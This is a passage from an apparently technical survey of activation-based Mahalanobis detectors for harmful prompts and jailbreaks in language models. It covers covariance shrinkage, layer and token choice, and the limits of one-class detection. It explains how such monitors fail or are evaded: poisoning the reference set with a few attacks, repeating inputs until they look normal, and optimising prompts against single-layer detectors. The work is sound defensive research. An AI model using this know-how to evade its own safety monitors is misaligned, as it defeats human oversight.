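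α = E / (E + V)

where E is the expected squared error of S, and V is the squared difference between Σ and the multiple of the identity that S is shrunk toward. The operator knows neither, but can estimate both from the reference set. E comes from how much the individual examples' contributions to S scatter around their average. As the sample grows, E falls and α goes to zero.

Yilun Chen, Ami Wiesel and colleagues (2010) proposed the oracle approximating estimator in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*. It aims at the same optimum but assumes Gaussian data, which gives a formula that needs only two sums:

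α = [(1 − 2/d) tr(S²) + (tr S)²] / [(N + 1 − 2/d) (tr(S²) − (tr S)²/d)]

with α capped at 1. It tends to help most when examples are few and the data really are close to Gaussian.

Both rules aim for an accurate matrix, which doesn't guarantee accurate detection. Squared error depends most on errors in the large variances, while the Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive to errors in the small ones. Suppose one of 4,096 directions holds half the total variance, much as *Model Internal Sleuthing* found in the middle layers of some language models, and each of the others has a variance of 1. With 5,000 examples, the Ledoit–Wolf formula gives an α of about 0.001, which raises the smallest variance estimates from 0.009 to only about 0.011, when they should be 1. New harmless inputs still score about 5.2 times their true value, compared with 5.5 without shrinkage. If that one direction had the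 same variance as the rest, the formula would correctly give α = 1.

When the dominant direction is a single outlier coordinate, the operator can avoid this by first dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) standardises the data this way before applying Ledoit–Wolf. Standardising helps less when the dominant direction is spread over many coordinates.

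Nonlinear shrinkage, which Ledoit and Wolf introduced in 2012, corrects each eigenvalue separately instead of moving them all toward one average. It uses all the sample eigenvalues to estimate how far each one is from its true value. In the example, it could leave the one large variance nearly unchanged and bring the others back close to 1. Like linear shrinkage, it minimises error in the covariance matrix, but it requires more computation.

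Many detectors add a fixed ridge term, replacing S with S + λI. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this and calls it shrinkage. The name is reasonable, because a ridge of λ = α/(1 − α) times the average variance ranks inputs in the same order as linear shrinkage. In the three-direction example, α = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 3.74.

Unlike α, λ depends on the scale of the activations. Chen and colleagues found that typical activation size differed by up to 34 times across six language models. If the variances differ by the square of that ratio, a λ that shrinks strongly in one model could be about a thousand times weaker in another.

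### Diagonal and reduced-rank alternatives

A diagonal covariance needs only 4,096 estimates instead of 8.4 million, and it has an inverse as long as every coordinate varies. But it discards all correlations between coordinates, and discarding them clearly lowered accuracy in Li's experiment with faulty sentences. Linear shrinkage weakens the correlations but keeps them.

A diagonal covariance is most useful when a detector needs several covariance matrices. Ten full matrices fitted on 40,960 inputs would have about 4,096 examples each, too few to make any of them invertible. Chen and colleagues used diagonal matrices for their Gaussian mixtures, which averaged an AUROC of 0.903 on the five larger models, compared with 0.893 for a single Gaussian with a full covariance. The mixture's extra groups evidently made up for the correlations that diagonal matrices ignore, though the ranking of the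 two methods varied from model to model.

Another option is to keep only the top principal components, the directions with the largest variance. *ReMaD* (2026) builds the inverse from a reduced set of eigenvectors because it holds that low-variance directions mostly magnify noise. In the three-direction example, keeping the top two components leaves weights of 0.01, 1 and 0. The two retained directions keep their full Mahalanobis weights, whereas shrinkage flattens all three. The discarded direction no longer contributes to the distance, however extreme the input is along it. This method would do badly on Janiak and colleagues' image model, where the low-variance directions worked best.

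Maciejewski and colleagues compared several of these choices on image models: a separate covariance for each class, one covariance shared by all classes, a diagonal covariance, and Euclidean distance. None was best in every case, and on some benchmarks Euclidean distance or the diagonal covariance beat the full Mahalanobis distance.

### What happens to detection

Few experiments vary the amount of shrinkage in a detector that uses a language model's activations, and most of these test detection of unfamiliar topics rather than harmful inputs.

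In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) isolated the effect of the covariance estimate. They trained RoBERTa to sort requests to a voice assistant using five examples per category, then tried to detect requests outside those categories. The AUROC was 0.850 when they computed the covariance matrix from the 60 training examples. Computing it from about 30,000 examples, with the same model, raised the AUROC to 0.989, so the activations already contained the information needed for detection.

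The first 400 examples brought most of the improvement, even though RoBERTa's activations have 768 dimensions and so S was not yet invertible. Training had probably concentrated most of the useful variation in far fewer than 768 directions.

They then compared ways of repairing the small-sample estimate. The table gives the AUROC with five examples per category, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Dataset | Examples used for S | S with pseudo-inverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf |
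|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| ROSTD, three broad categories | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.948 |

All three repairs helped greatly, and about equally, when examples were very scarce. On the first three datasets, the unrepaired distance did worse than the classifier's confidence. Calculating α by the Ledoit–Wolf method gained nothing here over fixing it at 0.1. With ten examples per category on CLINC150 (1,500 in all), S without repair did as well as either form of shrinkage (0.961, compared with 0.961 and 0.960).

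Balachandran tested the whole range from the full Mahalanobis distance to ordinary distance. The detector used 77 numbers per example, which mainly describe how a model's final representation changes when parts of its attention are switched off, so they are not activations in the usual sense. Moving toward ordinary distance improved the AUROC in most settings, by up to 0.08, but the full distance did slightly better in a minority of them.

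The 10% of directions with the highest variance contained about 90% of the difference between ordinary and unusual inputs. Yet 9–27% of the full distance's separation came from nearly constant directions that contained at most 0.5% of that difference. More data would not have fixed this, because those directions were uninformative even when estimated correctly.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives a general reason why no rule can use harmless data alone to choose the best way to measure distance. Only a few dimensions help detect any particular kind of unusual input, and the best choice depends on which dimensions those are. According to Balachandran, the paper also found that moving the covariance toward the identity matrix improved detection on a large image collection.

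The one test that involved harmful prompts favoured less regularisation. Chen and colleagues tried five ridge terms from 0.00001 to 0.1 on each of their six language models. The smallest gave the highest AUROC on every model, so the best value may be lower still. This is not surprising, since they fitted each detector on about 165,000 examples. With that many examples in 4,096 dimensions, estimation error would inflate the scores of fresh Gaussian inputs by only 2.5%. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how much regularisation an operator with 5,000 examples needs.

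Choosing λ by AUROC also requires harmful examples, so a detector tuned this way is no longer strictly one-class. An operator without such examples can compare settings only on harmless data, for instance by how stable the held-out scores are, and can't tell from this whether shrinkage has removed the directions in which an attack would show up. It seems sensible to collect at least ten harmless examples per dimension, use light shrinkage, and check whether changing α greatly affects which inputs fall near the threshold.

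### Memory, computation and running estimates

The operator doesn't have to store all the activations in order to compute S. A running estimate keeps a count n, a mean μ and a matrix M, which all start at zero. For each new activation x, it makes these updates:

n ← n + 1

δ = x − μ

μ ← μ + δ/n

M ← M + δ(x − μ)ᵀ

The last line uses the updated mean. At any point, S = M/n. This gives the same result as processing all the examples at once.

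Summing xxᵀ and subtracting the mean's contribution at the end can give very inaccurate variances for outlier coordinates. If a coordinate has a mean near 8,000 and a standard deviation of 1, its square is about 64 million. 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are spaced 4 apart, so rounding erases the variance of 1. The running update avoids most of this error, and 64-bit arithmetic reduces it further.

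For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the covariance matrix S takes up about 67 megabytes in 32-bit precision, compared with 670 megabytes for 40,960 stored activations. Storing one matrix for each of 32 layers takes about 2.1 gigabytes. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 8,192 numbers per activation, so its matrix takes up 268 megabytes per layer. A diagonal covariance for the smaller model has only 4,096 numbers per layer, which take up 16 kilobytes.

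Computation is a smaller concern. Inverting S takes on the order of 70 billion multiplications, roughly as many as an 8-billion-parameter model uses to process nine tokens, and the operator only has to do this once. Scoring an input takes about 17 million, or 0.2% of the computation for a single token. Running the reference prompts through the language model takes far more computation than fitting the detector.

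The operator can track gradual changes in harmless use by giving each new example a fixed small weight w, so that older examples count for less over time. The resulting estimate is about as precise as one from 2/w equally weighted examples. Matching the precision of 40,960 examples requires a w of about 0.00005, so the detector adapts only over tens of thousands of inputs. With a larger w, the detector adapts faster, but the small-sample errors return.

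A continuously updated detector also needs a rule for which inputs to include in its estimate. If it includes only inputs it did not flag, it leaves out the most unusual harmless ones, so the variances shrink and false alarms increase. If it includes every input, an attacker can make a type of input look ordinary by sending it often enough.

### Outliers and harmful examples in the reference set

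Suppose a fraction p of the reference set consists of harmful inputs that form one group. Let q be the squared distance of the group's centre from the harmless mean, measured with the clean covariance, and suppose the group has the same spread around its centre as the harmless inputs have around theirs. After the detector fits everything together, the extra score that a new input gains from belonging to the group falls from q to

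(1 − p)² q / (1 + p(1 − p) q)

However distant the group, this can never exceed (1 − p)/p. With 1% contamination the limit is 99.

For example, a group 50 standard deviations from the mean has q = 2,500, and a detector fitted to clean data would flag all of it. If the group makes up 1% of the reference set, its extra score is only about 95. In 4,096 dimensions, an input must score about 214 points above average to cross the 1% threshold, so most of the group would pass. At 0.1% contamination, the extra score is about 713, and the detector still flags the group.

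The same effect makes it easy to correct false alarms. After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to their detector's reference data, their monitor flagged 7.6% of such conversations instead of 98.4%, and average recall on harmful conversations stayed at 44.8%. Their training set had about 85,000 safe and unsafe conversations in total. Examples affect the covariance in the same way whether they were reviewed or included by mistake, so a few unnoticed attacks of one distinctive kind might just as easily stop the monitor from flagging similar attacks.

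Balachandran found a case of severe contamination by accident. A detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, because its reference set included office memos, the class it was supposed to flag. Removing the memos and retraining the model raised the AUROC to 0.911. Because retraining also changed the model, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contamination on the detector.

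In a follow-up on image classifiers, Balachandran kept each model fixed and changed only whether the reference set included the class to be detected. Across 20 settings, the better of two detectors, one of them Mahalanobis, had an AUROC between 0.25 and 0.78 when the class was included and between 0.81 and 1.00 when it was left out. A linear classifier trained with labels separated the class almost perfectly in both cases, so the information was still in the activations, but the detector treated the class as normal because it had been fitted to reference data that included it.

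Scattered outliers cause a milder form of the same problem. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that these outliers inflate the variance in their own directions, which hides unusual inputs that deviate the same way. Its method adjusts the covariance for each new input by reducing the variance along that input's direction, but only within the directions where the reference set varies least. This beat earlier methods in most of the paper's tests on image models. The subtraction can leave a matrix that is no longer a valid covariance, so the method needs extra conditions to keep the squared distance from turning negative.

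The classical remedy is the minimum covariance determinant, which fits the Gaussian to only the most tightly packed subset of the examples. It works better on low-dimensional data than on activations. In simulations by Maciejewski and colleagues, it widened the gap between training and fresh points, even with more than five examples per dimension.

An operator can also score the reference set against itself and inspect the most unusual members. This can find lone outliers, because a single strange example among 40,960 can score up to 40,959, but it misses the group that makes up 1% of the data, whose members score at most 99 points above average, about one standard deviation. Finding such a group requires a separate check, such as running a safety classifier over the reference set before fitting. The classifier will catch only the kinds of harm it can already detect.

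## Choosing the layer and the token position

A simple detector uses one of the thousands of activations that a prompt produces, and the choice affects which unusual inputs it can detect. There is no settled rule for choosing one. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that researchers in that related field often use the middle layer or compare a handful, such as layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and the last in a 32-layer model.

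### Why depth matters

The last layer can miss a deviation that stands out at an earlier one, even though each layer adds to the running total from earlier layers. The Mahalanobis distance measures a deviation against the spread of harmless inputs at the same layer, and that spread changes with depth. Suppose an odd choice of words shifts an activation by 3 along a direction in which harmless inputs have a standard deviation of 1 at layer 5. Later layers may leave the shift alone but add other information along that direction, raising the standard deviation to 6 by layer 25, where the same shift is only half a standard deviation.

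Roughly, early layers represent the tokens themselves and their close neighbours, middle layers represent more of what the passage means, and the last layers prepare to predict the next token. The request about an ex-partner's laptop consists of ordinary words, so it should look ordinary at early layers. It can stand out only where the model represents whose laptop it is. At the last layer it may look ordinary again, if the model is about to begin its answer as it begins most others.

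Li and colleagues published the first detailed evidence for this in text in 2021, using faulty sentences and a separate Gaussian for each layer. Their experiments are now dated because they used BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, 12-layer models that predate today's chat assistants.

In the lowest layers, the score largely followed word frequency, and rare tokens lay far from the mean even when nothing was wrong with the input. In RoBERTa, grammatical errors ("the cats won't eating the food") generally raised the score from layer 3 or 4 onward. Errors of meaning ("the cats won't bake the food") mostly raised it only from layer 9, although one set did so earlier. Well-formed but implausible sentences had no clear effect at any layer.

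In one test pair, prosecutors accuse defendants of committing a crime in the plausible sentence and sheriffs in the implausible one. RoBERTa's word predictions favoured the plausible word in 94% of such pairs, but the Gaussian score at layer 11 identified the implausible sentence in 49%, which is chance. The model evidently had the information needed to tell the sentences apart, but its activations for the implausible ones were not unusual, and trying more layers would not have helped. A Gaussian detector could miss a harmful request in everyday language for the same reason.

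RoBERTa's pattern held partly in BERT and XLNet, where only grammatical errors raised the score. The best layer overall was 9 in BERT, 11 in RoBERTa and 6 in XLNet. Accuracy dropped sharply at layer 12 in all three models. Li suggests this is probably because that layer specialises in the prediction task.

### Harmful prompts at different depths

Two studies from June 2026 follow harmful prompts through the layers of newer models. Neither uses a Gaussian score, so they are indirect evidence about where to fit one.

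Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, keep a bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, they sort the bank by distance from the new prompt's last-token activation and record the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts. This average should be low at every layer for a harmless prompt. They then pass the averages from all layers to an isolation forest, an anomaly detector that splits the data at random and scores a point by how few splits it takes to isolate it. The forest trains only on the ranks of harmless prompts, but those ranks depend on the malicious prompts in the bank, so this is not a one-class detector.

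For jailbreaks from AutoDAN, an automated attack, activations in the first ten layers or so were still fairly close together. Around layers 16 to 20 the jailbreaks lay nearer to the malicious prompts, and after about layer 22 they drifted toward the harmless ones. The later drift makes sense if a jailbreak works by getting the model to treat a harmful request like any other. A detector fitted only at a late layer would then measure the jailbreak where its activations look most ordinary.

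The AUROC, averaged over ten attacks, was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On the two Llama models, Zhang and colleagues also tested the shallow half (layers 0–15) and the deep half (layers 16–31) separately. The deep half did better than the shallow half, and all layers together did best.

The test data may overlap with the malicious bank, because the test jailbreaks all start from requests in AdvBench, a public collection that also supplied about a third of the bank. When a different collection supplied all the malicious examples, the AUROC on Llama 2 was still between 0.82 and 0.93, depending on the source of the harmless examples, so overlap cannot explain most of the result.

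Monitoring many layers may also make a detector harder to evade. In the same study, Zhang and colleagues optimised prompts to jailbreak Llama 2 and evade a particular detector at the same time. This succeeded in 62% of attempts against a detector that monitors a single layer, 48% against a classifier on the last layer, and 17% against their own many-layer detector. A single-layer detector doesn't constrain what the attacker does at the other layers. However, Zhang and colleagues' detector uses ranks, which change in jumps, so the attack had to optimise an approximation. This may have protected the detector as much as the number of layers did.

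In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) compared eight evenly spaced layers in each of three models. They multiplied each token's activation by the model's output matrix, as if that layer were the last, to get a provisional prediction of the next token. The entropy of this prediction measures how widely its probability is spread over the vocabulary. They then used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to see whether entropy tends to rise or fall over the course of the prompt. The table gives the AUROC of τ, averaged over six pairings of a harmful with a harmless dataset.

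| Approximate depth | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.593 | 0.666 | 0.683 |
| 12% | 0.604 | 0.579 | 0.679 |
| 26% | 0.622 | 0.770 | 0.678 |
| 41% | 0.600 | 0.765 | 0.758 |
| 54% | 0.651 | 0.819 | 0.832 |
| 69% | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| 82% | 0.842 | 0.711 | 0.689 |
| 97% | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.553 |

These figures are from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives an even lower value for Gemma's last layer, 0.458, which is below chance.

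Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal is strongest at roughly 50–85% of the model's depth. That holds for Kendall's τ, but other measures taken from the same activations behave differently. The share of steps between neighbouring tokens on which entropy moves in the expected direction reached 0.931 on Llama at 12% depth, only slightly below the 0.941 at 69%. Average entropy worked best at the last layer on Llama and Qwen. The best layer depends on the measure as well as the model, so there is no reason to expect a Mahalanobis detector to work best at the same layer as an entropy trend.

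It is also unclear how much of this signal concerns harm. When the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench, where they deal with sensitive subjects, the step measure's AUROC fell from 0.941 to about 0.35 on Llama and Qwen, meaning that harmless prompts tended to look more suspicious than harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparison with simple baselines such as prompt length to future work, so differences between the datasets may explain some of the high scores.

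Still, both studies are evidence against using the last layer by default. Bai and colleagues also found that middle layers worked best for a Gaussian detector of harmful requests.

### Which token, and how to pool

Attention in these models is causal, meaning that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token has access to the whole input. Its activation may still retain little trace of a detail from the middle of a long document, because the model has to use those 4,096 numbers to predict the next token.

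In a chat model, the last token is often a fixed marker that opens the assistant's turn. This is useful because every prompt then ends in the same token, so differences in the activation must come from the preceding tokens. However, it makes the earliest layers unsuitable. Before the first layer, the marker's vector is identical for all prompts, so there is no variance to fit, and in the next few layers attention has added little information from the prompt.

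Mean pooling averages the activations of all tokens at a layer, and the operator fits the Gaussian to these averages. *AdaptiveGuard* does this at the second-to-last layer. Because every token counts equally, a short unusual passage has little effect on the average of a long text. If ten tokens of a 1,000-token document deviate strongly, the average moves by only a hundredth of their mean deviation.

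Averages also depend on prompt length. If tokens varied independently, an average over 10 tokens would have ten times the variance of an average over 100, so a detector fitted mainly on long prompts would tend to flag short ones. The outlier coordinates described earlier make this worse, because a coordinate that is 8,000 at the first token and near zero elsewhere averages about 800 in a 10-token prompt and 80 in a 100-token prompt. Leaving the first token out of the average removes most of that effect.

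Max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens. This preserves brief spikes, but it mixes values from different tokens and misses unusually low values. The pooled values also tend to increase with input length, and they depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. When Feng and colleagues compared the three options, the last token performed best, but they had trained their classifier to output its classification at that position.

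Another approach is to score every token and pool the scores. Li's detector did this, and summing the token scores identified the faulty sentence in 83.0% of pairs, compared with 77.3% for taking the highest score. But the two sentences in each pair were nearly the same length. For prompts of varying length, a sum would mostly measure length, so the operator would have to use the average score or set separate thresholds for short and long inputs.

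### Scoring the prompt or the response

Scoring only the prompt lets the system act before the model writes anything, but the score can't depend on the response. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* points out this limitation for features taken from the last prompt token. Feng and colleagues' benchmark includes ordinary prompts followed by unusual responses, such as extreme flattery of the user. A detector that uses only the prompt can't distinguish these cases from the same prompts followed by good answers.

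Liu and colleagues report that harmful intent that is hard to find in a jailbreak prompt becomes visible in the activations as the model writes its answer. To use these activations, an operator needs a reference set of harmless responses, preferably from the same model, and has to accept that the model will have written part of a harmful answer before the detector flags it.

Checking repeatedly during the response also raises the false positive rate per response. With a 1% rate per token, about 87% of harmless 200-token responses would trigger at least one alarm if the scores were independent. Neighbouring tokens have similar scores, so the real figure would be lower but still far above 1%. The remedy is to record the highest score in each held-out harmless response and use those scores to set the threshold.

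### Combining layers

An operator who doesn't want to rely on one layer can fit a Gaussian at each layer and combine the scores. The scores first need a common scale, which the operator can get by subtracting each layer's average score on held-out harmless inputs and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose harmless scores have a standard deviation of 90 at one layer and 420 at another, as in the earlier example of heavy-tailed activations. An input that scores 270 points above average at the layer with the smaller spread is three standard deviations out. If the operator adds the raw scores instead and the layers vary independently, the sum has a standard deviation of about 430, so the same 270 points are only 0.6 standard deviations.

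Even when scores share a common scale, averaging them across layers can hide an anomaly confined to one layer. The table shows scores, in standard deviations, for two invented inputs. The thresholds assume that scores for harmless inputs are normally distributed and independent between layers.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Input B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
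| Threshold for 1% false positives | | | 1.65 | 2.58 |

Averaging misses input A, although layer 20 alone would have caught it. The maximum catches A but misses B, which is moderately unusual at both layers. The contrast is greater with 32 layers. An input that is at the mean for 31 of them would have to be about 13 standard deviations from the mean at the remaining layer to exceed the threshold on the average, but only about 3.4 to exceed the threshold on the maximum.

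The scores of harmless inputs at different layers will be correlated, since each layer builds on the one before. A detector can use this by treating the layer scores as a short vector and looking for unusual combinations. If the two scores in the example had a correlation of 0.9, input A's pair (0, 3) would have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 47, well above the 1% threshold of 9.2. With 32 layers, this method needs only a 32-by-32 covariance matrix, which can be estimated from a few hundred held-out inputs.

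Darrin and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, tested such combinations on more than 180 pairs of ordinary and unusual datasets in four languages, using BERT, RoBERTa and related models trained as text classifiers. One of their baselines follows Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, who average the activations over layers and then compute a single score. The table gives average AUROCs with the Mahalanobis distance.

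| How the detector uses the layers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.92 |
| Average of the layer scores | 0.74 |
| Median of the layer scores | 0.75 |
| Activations averaged first, then one score | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the layer scores | 0.90 |
| Isolation forest on the layer scores | 0.94 |

Plain averaging of the Mahalanobis distance across layers did far worse than using the last layer alone. With cosine similarity instead, averaging scored 0.93, against 0.92 for the last layer. Cosine similarity has the same range at every layer, so differences in scale between layers are a likely cause of the poor Mahalanobis result.

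Darrin and colleagues stress that the last layer is rarely the best for any particular dataset. However, it came within 0.02 of the isolation forest on average, probably because training a classifier concentrates useful information in that layer. A chat model's last layer is instead used to predict the next token, so combining layers might bring a larger gain. Zhang and colleagues' detector is in effect a successor that applies an isolation forest to one number per layer.

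The operator can also join the activations from several layers end to end and fit one Gaussian to the result. For layers 10 and 20, the squared distance splits into two parts:

D²(both layers) = D²(layer 10) + D²(layer 20, given layer 10)

The last term measures how far the activation at layer 20 is from what the Gaussian predicts from layer 10. It can flag inputs whose activations look ordinary at each layer but change unusually between the two, which no combination of separate layer scores can do reliably.

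Fitting one Gaussian to several layers together requires a much larger covariance matrix. Two layers have 8,192 dimensions together, and all 32 have 131,072. The matrix for all 32 would take up 69 gigabytes, and ten examples per dimension would mean 1.3 million harmless prompts. Neighbouring layers also hold nearly the same vector, so many directions of the joint Gaussian have very little variance. Shrinkage raises the estimated variance in these directions, which removes much of the evidence about what changed between layers.

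### Choosing a layer without harmful examples

Researchers often compute the AUROC at every layer and report the highest. Choosing a layer this way uses harmful prompts, as tuning the ridge term does, so the detector is no longer strictly one-class. Nikolenko and colleagues chose a depth of 69% because it was the best on average across their three models, so they call their analysis of depth exploratory. If they had picked the best layer for each model separately, the average AUROC of Kendall's τ would have risen from 0.782 to 0.831 with no change to the method.

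Part of the gain from picking the layer with the highest test AUROC is luck. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts, the measured AUROC of a layer whose true AUROC is 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03. If 32 layers all had a true AUROC of 0.80 and their errors were independent, the highest measured AUROC would be about 0.86. In practice the errors are correlated because every layer is tested on the same prompts, which reduces this upward bias but doesn't remove it.

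Making the choice on separate data solves this statistical problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picks the layer for its probes by cross-validation on the training set, so the choice cannot inflate results on the evaluation sets. This is good practice for a probe, which needs labelled examples anyway. But it would tune a one-class detector to known harms, and the best layer for those may be wrong for a new attack. In image models, *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that different kinds of unusual input produced the strongest response at different layers, and no single layer suited them all.

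The simplest way to choose a layer without harmful data is to fix it in advance, for instance at two thirds of the model's depth. That fraction still comes from other people's experiments with harmful prompts, but it can't have been fitted to the operator's own test. The operator can also avoid the choice by using all layers and training an isolation forest on the layer scores of harmless inputs. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports consistent gains from selecting and combining layers with an entropy-based score that needs no training, though on image models.

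An operator could also hold out one kind of harmless use, such as all coding questions, and see at which layers the detector flags it as unfamiliar. This would at least reveal layers where the detector responds only to rare words or prompt length. But the test risks favouring layers that are sensitive to topic, and a harmful request may differ from harmless ones in intent but not in topic.

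## Whether unusual inputs are harmful inputs

The argument that distance from harmless inputs is a good guide to harm has four premises:

1. Harmful prompts fall where harmless ones are rare.
2. The reference set covers the harmless uses that will come up later.
3. The activations at the chosen layer and token preserve the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.
4. The operator can estimate the density of harmless activations well enough.

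The table shows why the first two matter so much. It assumes a reference set of ordinary English chat.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | "How do I reset the password on my laptop?" The detector correctly lets it pass. | The same question about an ex-partner's laptop. The detector wrongly lets it pass. |
| **Unfamiliar** | A request for a soup recipe in Swahili. The detector wrongly flags it. | A request for help reading an ex-partner's messages, written in code. The detector correctly flags it. |

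The detector is designed to flag unfamiliar requests, so it wrongly flags harmless requests that are unfamiliar and misses harmful ones that are familiar. A better density estimate would not help, because the recipe really is far from the reference set and the question about the ex-partner's laptop is close to it. Recall is roughly the share of harmful requests that are unfamiliar, and the false positive rate is roughly the share of harmless requests that are unfamiliar. Both depend on what people send at least as much as on the detector.

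### Whether harmful prompts are rare among harmless ones

Ganguly and colleagues treat adversarial prompts as out-of-distribution by definition. That is true if the term means only that a prompt comes from a different source than the reference set, since attackers and ordinary users are different sources. But the detector measures only where a prompt's activations lie, and prompts from different sources can have activations in the same place. In an extreme case, an account owner and a thief type exactly the same question about resetting a password. The activations are then identical, and no detector that uses the prompt alone can tell the two people apart.

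The formal set-up in the same paper makes the premise look sounder than it is. It describes the harmful distribution as adversarial prompts, toxic content or off-topic queries, so flagging a harmless off-topic input, such as a soup recipe, counts as a success.

Ganguly and colleagues also argue that attacks must depart from natural language to work, which is an empirical claim. It fits prompts that have to get around safety training, since the detector mainly has to catch disguised requests if the model already refuses the bluntest harmful ones. But the question about the ex-partner's laptop needs no disguise. The model may answer it because it resembles ordinary technical support, and the detector would let it pass for the same reason.

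They also prove that some of their measurements shift whenever safe and harmful prompts have different distributions, even if both occupy the same region. Those results concern averages over many prompts. If 60% of harmful prompts and 40% of harmless ones were about passwords, you could see the difference in a large sample of each, but a single question about passwords would be weak evidence of harm.

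Bayes' rule shows what a detector fitted only on harmless inputs leaves out:

odds that x is harmful = (share of harmful inputs / share of harmless inputs) × p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)

The Gaussian estimates only the density of an input among harmless inputs. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a recipe in Swahili and a coded message are equally rare among harmless requests, so the Gaussian gives them the same score. If the recipe is as rare among harmful requests as among harmless ones, the probability that it is harmful stays at 0.1%. If the coded message is 1,000 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, the probability that it is harmful is about 50%.

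Ranking inputs by their density among harmless ones gives the same order as ranking them by this ratio with p(x | harmful) replaced by a uniform density. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) traces this interpretation to earlier work on density scoring. The detector therefore behaves as if harmful inputs were spread evenly over the space of activations. Real harmful prompts probably cluster around particular aims and techniques, and some of those clusters may overlap with harmless use.

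Attackers can also optimise inputs to evade detectors that use a model's activations, according to *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024).

### Whether the reference set covers future harmless use

Operators often begin with public collections of instructions because these are clean and easy to obtain, but real users write differently. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how much this difference affects several detectors, none of them Gaussian. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

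Zhang and colleagues' many-layer detector flagged 11.6–27.2% of the real prompts, depending on the language model. A linear probe flagged 12.4–19.8%, and even a simple check of how improbable the text was, which uses no activations, flagged 12.2–17.4%. Because each threshold came from only 200 prompts, chance alone could have raised the rate to about 9%, but most results were higher. A threshold from an equally small sample of real prompts produced fewer false alarms, so sample size doesn't explain the high rates.

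Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought the false positive rate of Zhang and colleagues' detector back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered detection. Averaged over twelve families of jailbreaks, detection fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3, so much of the earlier detection had depended on the extra false alarms. For one family on Llama 2, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small error in the threshold can therefore determine whether the detector catches an entire kind of attack.

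A Gaussian detector has the same weakness, and its mean and covariance also come from the reference set, so a poorly chosen set distorts the scores as well as the threshold. Using recent traffic to set the mean, covariance and threshold should help. But recent traffic may include attacks, which can make later attacks of the same kind look normal. It also can't include uses that don't exist yet, such as questions about next month's software release.

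Unfamiliar topics do not always raise a detector's score. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested a one-class detector on harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics, which were far from the topics of its training data. On all three models, these questions scored about the same as ordinary safe prompts and well below attacks. The detector was not Gaussian and the models also take images, so the result may not apply to Gaussian detectors on text-only models. Still, it suggests that a new topic affects the score only if it changes the features that the detector measures. A change of language evidently changes those features, since Feng and colleagues found false alarms on Swahili.

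### Whether the activations preserve the difference

A detector cannot flag a difference that the activations don't contain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* presents this as a general flaw in methods such as the Mahalanobis distance. The operator wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but these methods measure only how far its features are from those of the training data.

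In one of the paper's experiments, an image classifier learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and the detector then had to flag dogs. The classifier's task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats, so the two classes overlapped almost completely in its feature space. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To measure how much of the error comes from information missing from the features, the researchers trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of ordinary and unusual images. They treat its remaining error as the part no detector using those features could avoid. On a difficult near-OOD test, that error was still over 5% for the largest model, which had trained on images from across the internet.

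Much of the rest came from irrelevant directions, which differ from one kind of unusual input to another. The Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average when the researchers kept only the principal components that worked best, but they could identify those components only by using the unusual images.

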